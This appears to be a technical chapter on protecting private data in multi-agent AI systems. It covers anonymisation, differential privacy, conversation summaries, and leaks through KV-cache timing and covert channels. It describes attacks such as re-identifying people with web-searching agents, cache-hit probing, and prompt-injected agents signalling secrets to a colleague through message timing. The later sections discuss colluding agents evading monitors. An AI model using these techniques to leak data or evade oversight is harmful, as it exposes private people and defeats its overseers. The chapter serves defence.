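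The sanitiser can be modelled as a function f from texts to outputs. It prevents Marco from learning the reason for Priya's absence if f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in that reason. This is non-interference for a single step, and no later processing of the output can undo it. Someone with the right to relax the passage's label must still release the output.

Fixed fields can meet this condition if ordinary code copies them from a staff calendar that doesn't contain the reason. If a model fills them in from the passage, the reason could affect its choices. Eight departments, a yes/no field and twelve months allow 192 possible outputs, so the capacity is at most 7.6 bits. The memory entries in Wang and colleagues' system also have separate fields for a lesson and the situation it applies to, but both hold prose, so there is no useful limit on their capacity.

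Proving anything similar about the other three methods would require a definition of which words are private. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no such definition exists for free text, because whether a phrase is private depends on context. For example, "knee surgery" is harmless in a textbook but sensitive in a note about Priya. Researchers therefore test these methods by attacking their output.

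### Why removing names is not enough

Details that many people share can identify one person when combined. Suppose a postal area has 10,000 residents, half of them women, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days. The expected number of other women there with Priya's exact birth date is about

10,000 × ½ × 1/29,200 ≈ 0.17,

so she is probably the only one. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, cite an earlier finding that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Marco needs even less, because he is choosing among colleagues, and only one of them runs sales in Cardiff.

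Krčo and colleagues measured this risk with texts about 100 synthetic people based on US census data. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as birth date, state and occupation. They anonymised each text with a tool, then used GPT-4.1 to guess the identifiers. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or enough indirect ones that fewer than five Americans were likely to match.

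| Tool | Identifiers in standard form | In unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure, Microsoft's commercial tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt by Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |

The researchers chose people who were easy to single out, so the rates are useful for comparing tools on hard cases, not for estimating the risk for an average text. Azure did well partly because it also removed a lot of harmless text. When identifiers were in standard form, most of the remaining risk came from indirect identifiers, of the same kind as "runs sales" and "won the city's marathon".

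An attacker who already knows something about Priya can also search for her in a large set of sanitised records. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker three facts about a patient, reworded so that they didn't match the record exactly. The attacker found the right medical record 92% of the time when the records were unsanitised, and 79% of the time after Azure had sanitised them. Azure's output still revealed 74% of the information in the records, compared with 85% for the untouched records, so removing identifiers had made little difference.

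### Rewriting against a model that guesses

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, let an attacking model guide the rewriting:

1. The attacking model reads the current text and tries to infer each attribute on a list, such as age, occupation and location.
2. A second model receives the text and these inferences, and it removes or generalises whatever gave the attributes away.
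3. The loop repeats until the attacker can't infer anything on the list, or a fixed number of rounds is over.

The loop can catch clues that name removal misses. In one of the paper's examples, a person mentions walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the phrase refers to the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show, held in Glendale. On real Reddit comments, three rounds of the loop reduced the share of attributes a model inferred correctly from 66.3% to 45.3%.

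The result depends heavily on which attributes are on the list. When Krčo and colleagues gave the loop the exact attributes in their benchmark, it cut re-identification to 2% for identifiers in standard form. With Presidio's generic list, the rate was 56%. A list of common attributes would probably omit details such as winning a marathon.

Agents that search the web make such details more dangerous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an agent. It identified 226 people correctly (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, costing $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their real profiles are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.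 But as far as the researchers could verify, the agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had redacted before publication.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) adapts the rewriting loop to this threat in a system called AURA. A model with web search first looks for details in the text that could identify its subject and adds them to the list. The loop then marks the risky phrases, and another model writes several sets of replacements for only those phrases. The system picks the set that reveals the least. If sets tie, it picks the one that loses the least information.

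AURA and other methods were tested on 53 interview transcripts against three web-searching models. Usefulness is the share of facts about the interviewees and their views, checked in pairs, that a model could still recover from the sanitised text.

| Method | Interviewees re-identified, of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with a detailed prompt | 23–33 | 96.5% |
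| Staab and colleagues' loop | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with the list adapted to each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Noisy word choice, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Noisy word choice, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The 53 transcripts came from a set of 1,250, and an earlier attack had already identified someone in each of them, so typical interviews carry less risk. Even the best results, with zero successes in 53 attempts, are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.5%, by the earlier calculation for clean tests. Text that has been published also remains exposed to better attacks developed later.

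### Differential privacy and its neighbours

Differential privacy replaces the test with a proof. It requires a release to look almost the same whether or not any one record was in the data. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private when, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

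Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose 40 employees, including Priya, have asked the company's assistant about sick leave. The company publishes 40 + z, where z is a random whole number with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Without Priya, the true count would be 39, which changes the probability of each published number by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, the published count is within two of the true count 93% of the time. If Marco thought there was a 10% chance that Priya had asked, the published count can raise his estimate to at most 23%, even if he knows whether everyone else asked, because his initial odds of 1 to 9 can grow by a factor of at most 2.72.

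Any later processing of the published number keeps the guarantee as long as it doesn't use the private data again. But the ε values of separate releases add up, so ten such counts have a total ε of 10. The total has to include the ε values of other agents' releases about the same records.

With text, it isn't obvious what counts as one record. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of private synthetic data, call this choice the privacy unit. For Priya's surgery, there are three natural options:

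- **One message.** If Priya mentions her surgery in ten messages, the factor for all ten together is e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 at ε = 1.
- **All of one person's messages.** This covers everything Priya wrote, but not Alex's note about her or a colleague's get-well message.
- **One secret.** This covers every passage that mentions the surgery, whoever wrote it. Somebody has to find all those passages, which brings back the problem of defining what is private.

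Even with the right unit of privacy, differential privacy doesn't keep a widely shared fact confidential. If sixty employees mention that the Cardiff office is closing, a differentially private count will come out near sixty and reveal the closure. Differential privacy permits this because the disclosure doesn't depend on any single record, even though the closure may be the most sensitive fact in the data.

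### How ε limits leakage

The link to leakage is simplest when one text is the whole dataset and any two possible texts are neighbours, which is called local differential privacy. As before, let C(x, y) be the probability of output y when the text is x. Gonze and colleagues give the condition as

C(x, y) ≤ e^ε · C(x′, y) for all x, x′ and y.

Pick any fixed text x₀. Then

Σ_y maxₓ C(x, y) ≤ Σ_y e^ε · C(x₀, y) = e^ε,

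because the probabilities for x₀ add up to 1. The capacity is therefore at most log₂ e^ε, or about 1.44ε bits. The factor e^ε also limits what the single most revealing output can tell an attacker, whereas capacity limits only the average over outputs.

### Noisy words

One way to privatise a text is to replace each word at random. A typical rule picks a replacement w with probability proportional to e^(ε·s(w)/2), where the score s(w), between 0 and 1, measures how well w fits. Suppose the original word scores 1 and 9,999 others score 0. At ε = 10, the original survives with probability 148/(148 + 9,999), or about 1.5%, so almost every word in the text changes. At ε = 30, it survives 99.7% of the time, and the text stays nearly intact.

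Real scores are less extreme, so the change is more gradual. When Li and colleagues tested DP-MLM, a method of this kind, the text lost all its usefulness at ε = 10 and recovered 59.3% of it at ε = 140. These values apply to each word, so ε = 10 adds up to 290 for the 29 words about Priya, and a factor of e^290 rules out practically nothing. Any protection at such values has to come from the garbling itself, and only tests can measure that protection.

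Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* why word-level noise damages text so much. "The movie is excellent" and "This is a superb film" mean the same but share almost no words, so noise strong enough to hide the difference in wording also destroys the sentence.

Methods that add noise to a representation of the whole text do somewhat better, but still need very large values of ε. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) compares several of these methods on Reddit posts about mental health. At ε = 250, the rewritten posts scored 0.10 to 0.22 for coherence, compared with 0.39 for the originals. At ε = 1,500, they scored 0.30 to 0.33.

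### Private synthetic text

A company that needs only realistic examples can generate new documents that resemble its private ones. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that synthetic data isn't automatically private, since a model can memorise its training data and reproduce it. Xin and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small, old language model, with and without differential privacy to write synthetic medical notes. They measured the notes' usefulness by how well another model answered exam questions using them.

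| Notes | Information an attacker could recover | Questions answered correctly | Coherence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 69% | 3.79 |
| Synthetic, no added privacy | 48% | 61% | 3.48 |
| Synthetic, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% | 2.23 |
| Synthetic, ε = 3 | 8% | 41% | 2.04 |
| No notes at all | – | 44% | – |

The private notes were worse than no notes. One said a patient's physical examination was normal, then listed a racing pulse and tenderness throughout the back and limbs. A stronger generator might lose less, so these figures are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what current models can achieve.

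Newer methods add the noise where it damages the text less. Pang and colleagues convert each private document to an embedding, group similar embeddings and add noise to the groups. A language model then writes new text whose embedding is close to one of the noisy results. Because the model never reads the private documents, its text has the same privacy guarantee as those results. On two datasets, this method produced more realistic and useful text than two earlier approaches. *DP-RFT* (2026) also keeps the private documents from the model that generates the text. That model works from public prompts and learns from a differentially private score of how closely its text resembles the private collection.

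### Summaries of many conversations

Often people need only a summary of what many users discuss, not the documents themselves. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for learning how people use its assistant, Claude. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries and drops small groups. Another model describes each remaining group, again without private details, and an auditing model removes any description that still contains them. In an analysis of 5,000 conversations, these layers reduced private information to undetectable levels.

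Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a similar system with a proof:

1. The system converts each conversation to an embedding and finds group centres with a differentially private algorithm.
2. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the group sizes and skips groups that appear too small.
3. A model picks at most five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
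4. A model writes each group's summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The ε values of the stages add up. In the strictest setting, finding centres costs 2, counting keywords 1, counting group sizes 1 and choosing the keyword list 1, for a total of 5. The table shows how many of the topics found by an ordinary Clio-like system survived:

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
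| No privacy | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Liu and colleagues call the last setting "high privacy", but ε = 5 still allows the odds that a particular conversation is in the data to increase by a factor of 148. In the worst case, Marco's suspicion could rise from 10% to 94%. The guarantee also covers only one conversation, not everything a user has written.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio running on invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones. The attackers could add their own conversations and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy used Claude models, they identified the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when they guessed without seeing Clio's output. In a related test where they knew five symptoms, the auditing model flagged none of the 163 summaries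 that revealed a disease.

The attack works much less often on larger collections. Among 100,000 chats, it extracted the disease of 2% of targets with Claude models, although every disease the attackers named was correct. Anthropic's real analyses can cover millions of chats. In August 2026 the company began a pilot giving outside researchers access to the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that external testers had failed to re-identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers' audit did not consider outsiders who add conversations to the data.

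They also attacked a version of Urania. When they named a disease, they were right 15% to 51% of the time at ε = 25, depending on the model, and 58% to 100% of the time at ε = 50. Urania's noise helps because it can put an unrelated disease into a summary, so an attacker can't trust the diseases it finds there. Of the methods tested here, only this noise gave protection that didn't depend on a model spotting the private detail.

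### A message about one person

Noise barely affects a count of forty people, but it ruins a message about one. Suppose the agent must tell the team in which month Priya will return, with local differential privacy. If it names the right month with probability at least a, whatever the truth is, it must also name each of the eleven wrong months with probability at least a/e^ε. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

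a ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + 11).

At ε = 1, the agent would be right at most 20% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it would need an ε of about 5.3, which lets a reader's odds grow by a factor of roughly 200. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off, because the message is useful only if it changes when Priya's return date does.

Differential privacy therefore suits questions such as how many employees will be on leave in May, where no one person's answer matters much. Fixed fields are better for the note about Priya because they let the team learn the exact month while the mention of surgery stays in Alex's notes, provided Priya agrees to share the month.

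## Leaks through timing, message size and refusals

Fixed fields can keep Priya's surgery out of the text Marco reads, but he also sees when a message arrives, how long it is and whether the agent refused to answer. Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in 1973 as the confinement problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells Lampson's example, in which a customer gives confidential data to a service program that sends a bill to the program's owner. The owner must see the bill but not the data. If the program sets the amount, it can encode some of the data in the exact figure.

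The remedy in this case is for the customer to write the bill and the owner to accept or reject it. Lampson doubted that anyone could find and close every such route in even a moderately complicated system. He advised reducing the capacity of the routes that remain.

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel leaks information by accident, while a covert channel is a deliberate use of something not meant to carry information. If Alex's agent answers more slowly after a bad quarter because it has more to read, the delay is a side channel. The same delay would be a covert channel if hostile instructions made the agent wait on purpose. Background noise may hide an accidental signal, but a deliberate sender can repeat the signal until it gets through, so a defence has to limit the maximum amount of information the channel can carry.

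Labels alone don't stop either kind of leak, because a platform checks labels when an agent sends data, and a delay isn't data. The table shows what Marco might notice.

| What Marco notices | How it could depend on Priya's sales | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | The agent runs extra checks after a bad quarter | Release replies at set times |
| Message length | Bad news needs a longer explanation | Fixed-size messages or fixed fields |
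| Order of visible tool calls | The agent opens the hiring calendar only after a good quarter | Make the same calls in the same order, or hide them |
| A blocked action | The check blocks a reply only if it draws on the preview | Give the same answer whatever the reason |
| An unusually fast reply | Another agent has already sent the model the same text | Separate caches |

In *AgenticOS*, a proposed operating system for agents, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that information can also leak through how often an agent calls a tool and whether a tool is present.

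Most of the proofs in earlier sections, including LLMbda's, leave out these effects. The proof about LLMbda's interpreter also assumes that nothing carries over from other conversations, and a cache shared between users can break that assumption.

### How a shared cache reveals text

Before a model writes its first token, it computes internal vectors, called keys and values, for every token in the prompt. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with an identical beginning have identical keys and values for that part. Serving systems save them in a KV cache and reuse them. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter model and a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it.

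Suppose every agent in the workplace begins its prompts with the same standing instructions, and Alex's agent adds Priya's preview after them. If Marco can send the model those instructions followed by his guess at the preview, a fast reply suggests that another agent recently sent the same text.

How much Marco learns depends on what he already knows. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system, matches text in blocks of 16 tokens by default. To guess a block of unknown text, he would have to search about 10⁸³ possibilities. But if he knows the template and lacks only one figure, he can test one value with each request. Addagada therefore argues that large blocks protect free text but not forms.

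Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, could not extract other users' prompts token by token in practice. They could not reliably detect one additional matching token, and repeating a test doesn't help much because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache. They too expected templates to be easier targets.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the time gap grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and disappears under heavy load, when queues cause most of the delay. On a live service, Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size. For vLLM, the security advisory *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (OSV, 2025) reports nearly perfect detection with eight shared tokens, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-46570* (OSV, 2025), rates the severity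 as low, at 2.6 out of 10.

A cache can also affect the output. When Gu and colleagues repeated a prompt to an OpenAI embedding model, the numbers in the fast replies differed slightly from those in the normal replies. They suspect that the cache stored its values at lower precision.

### What providers isolate

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and seven of these shared a cache among all their customers. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

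A year later, Fahey (2026) found in *CacheProbe* that a middleman can undo this isolation. OpenRouter forwards requests to many providers, by default under its own accounts, so a provider sees all of OpenRouter's users as one customer. In November and December 2025, Fahey sent random prompts from one account and prompts with the same beginning from another, 250 times for each set-up.

| Provider | Direct, two accounts | Through OpenRouter, two accounts | Through OpenRouter, each user's own provider key |
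|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Sharing in 100% of tests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear timing difference | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Sharing in 4.8% of tests | No sharing found |

OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code. Fahey sent an invitation but received no reply.

The Groq and OpenAI results came from a response field that gives the number of tokens read from the cache. This field can be a better signal than timing. Groq's cached replies were slower on average in one of Fahey's tests, and Gu and colleagues found no timing difference at DeepSeek even though its responses reported cache hits. A platform should therefore hide this field from its users.

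By late 2026, OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* both stated that organisations never share caches. Alex and Marco work for the same organisation, so this rule doesn't separate them. Anthropic also separates caches by workspace within an organisation on some platforms, but not on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. OpenAI lets developers attach a key to each request and says separate keys help prevent "cache-hit probing". In 2025, Fahey described this key as only a hint about which server to use, so the protection may depend on the model's age.

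A cache entry derives from a prompt, so it needs the prompt's label. A platform could choose the keys based on these labels, using one key for each set of readers. Alex's and Priya's agents could then reuse each other's work on the preview, while a guess from Marco's agent would never match it. Alex might still notice that Priya's agent had used the preview recently.

### What cache defences cost

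Giving each user a separate cache removes the timing signal between users, but the model then has to process shared text again for each user. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that isolation increased ordinary users' median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. Gu and colleagues expected isolation to have little effect on performance because different users' prompts rarely share long beginnings. That seems wrong for agents, whose prompts often start with the same long instructions and tool descriptions.

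Addagada proposes sharing the cache for the common instructions and keeping separate caches from the first private block onwards. This would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing when there are 2,000 common tokens and 119 private ones, and 63% when there are 1,500 common tokens. Addagada calculated these figures from the measured speeds and tested the defence only in simulation. The defence also requires someone to place the boundary before any private text.

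Other defences, such as SafeKV, isolate only the cache entries that a classifier flags as sensitive. According to *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026), SafeKV added 12% to the wait for the first token on a large model, compared with 50% for fully separate caches. But it does not protect secrets that the classifier misses.

CacheSolidarity tracks who reuses cached text, regardless of what the text means. When a second user reuses an entry, the system flags it, and from then on other users can't continue from that entry into text someone else cached. It reduced latency by up to 30% compared with separate caches. Pennas and colleagues prove a form of non-interference that doesn't cover secrets in the first block of a prompt or correct guesses at text that nobody else has reused yet. In four collections of real prompts, at most 1.35%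 had a secret in the first block, and an attacker could recover an average of 3.2% on the first try.

Mirage keeps the shared cache but delays the reply, so that reused text looks as slow as new text. The processor serves other requests during the delay, and throughput was up to 1.6 times that of isolation. To avoid slowing everyone, Mirage starts the delay only after users have tried many different continuations of the same sensitive text. Yan and Zhang reason that an attacker needs many guesses to recover a long secret. Marco may need only one or two guesses to learn whether sales went up or down, so separate caches are the better defence in his case.

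### When agents exchange internal state

In some multi-agent systems, one agent deliberately passes its KV cache to another instead of writing a message. This saves time and preserves detail that a summary would lose. However, the cache also contains traces of everything in the first agent's context, which neither a person nor a text filter can read.

Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, train a transformation that each cache goes through before another agent receives it. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the private input from the transformed cache. Training alternates between the two:

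1. The decoder learns to lower its reconstruction loss, L_rec, which measures how badly it recovers the private input.
2. The transformation learns to raise that loss while keeping the task loss, L_task, low.

With φ for the settings of the transformation, ψ for those of the decoder and β for the weight given to privacy, the goal is

min_φ max_ψ (L_task − β L_rec).

The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign, which would reverse both privacy goals, but its description of the training matches the version here. The results for four agents using a small Qwen model were:

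| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Helpfulness, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected caches | 87.1% | 0.78 |
| PrivAct, which restricts what agents say | 84.5% | 0.61 |
| ADAPT, which adds random noise | 33.2% | 0.29 |
| LCGuard | 21.6% | 0.71 |

PrivAct barely reduced the attacks because it controls the agents' words, not their internal state. LCGuard did much better, but it has no proof, and a stronger decoder than those tested might recover more. The results for one LLaMA model also need checking, since the paper lists identical attack and helpfulness figures for two benchmarks.

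A success rate of one in five is still too high for Priya's preview. A cache computed from the preview should keep the label {Alex, Priya} even after the transformation, and the platform should refuse to pass it to Marco's agent. LCGuard could then reduce what agents inside the compartment learn beyond their task.

### Fixed sizes, set times and uniform errors

Zhao and colleagues' design puts a gateway between agents and the outside world. The gateway accepts only messages with a fixed structure, pads them to set sizes and controls when they leave. The system also gives each agent fixed slices of processor time, so that one agent's workload has less effect on another's speed. This wastes capacity when one agent's slice goes unused while another agent has work to do.

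Padding hides a message's length from someone who sees the traffic but can't read it. It is less effective against Marco, who can read the message and ignore the padding, so the platform needs fixed fields in the messages he can read. If the gateway splits long messages, the number of parts also leaks information.

A uniform error message hides why an action failed. The memory service MemClaw, for example, replies "not found" to forbidden lookups. That reply must take equally long whether or not the note exists, because otherwise the delay from the permission check reveals the difference. Uniform errors also make faults harder to fix. A platform can record the real reason in a log entry that carries the label of the data involved, so that Alex may be able to read the entry even if Marco may not.

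Rate limits and batching reduce the remaining leakage. Suppose hostile instructions make Alex's agent signal to Marco by posting or not posting a harmless message each minute. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so the channel can carry up to 480 bits a day. Priya's six-digit sales figure takes 20 bits and would leak in 20 minutes. The table shows the effect of releasing at most one fixed-size message at each set time.

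| Release times | Bits a day, at most | Average wait for a message |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 480 | 30 seconds |
| Every 15 minutes | 32 | 7.5 minutes |
| Every hour | 8 | 30 minutes |
| Every hour, with a message even if there is no news | 0 | 30 minutes |

These figures cover only whether a message appears, because label checks apply to its content. The zero in the last row also requires the gateway to send the message itself, so that a stalled agent can't hold it back. Ten agents with separate limits of one signal a minute could together send 4,800 bits, so they need a shared limit.

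Random delays are a weaker remedy. If they garble each signal with probability p, the rate that careful coding can sustain is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per signal. With one signal in ten wrong, this is 0.53, so the channel could still carry about 255 bits a day.

### When one bit is enough

Even eight bits of leakage a day may be too many. Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on leakage doesn't limit harm when the sender and receiver can both reason about what matters. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging fact in a file, but two capable agents may each work out that the important question is whether Priya's report will lead to redundancies. The sender then needs to leak only a "yes" or "no", which takes one bit.

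This is consistent with the earlier result that a one-bit answer can at most double an attacker's expected gain, because that result assumes that gains are never negative. Suppose Marco can bet on the company's shares, winning £100 if he is right and losing £100 if he is wrong, and thinks a rise and a fall equally likely. If one bit tells him which way the price will go, his expected gain rises from zero to £100, so no fixed multiple can limit the increase.

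Schroeder de Witt concludes that a leakage limit also limits harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the uncertainty about that fact.

Learned agents make the first two hard to establish because nobody can fully specify and certify their behaviour, and agents trained together may settle on conventions that an outsider can't predict. Capable models can also send signals through content they are permitted to share. Greater capability helps monitors too, but Schroeder de Witt expects it to help the communicating agents more.

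The note offers an argument without an experiment, so it doesn't show how often agents would do this. They wouldn't need a motive, though, because an attacker could inject instructions telling Alex's agent which fact to send. For a yes/no fact with even odds, the third condition allows less than one bit in total for as long as the fact stays secret. Hourly batching exceeds that limit on the first morning. It is safer to keep a fact such as planned redundancies away from any agent that Marco can observe.
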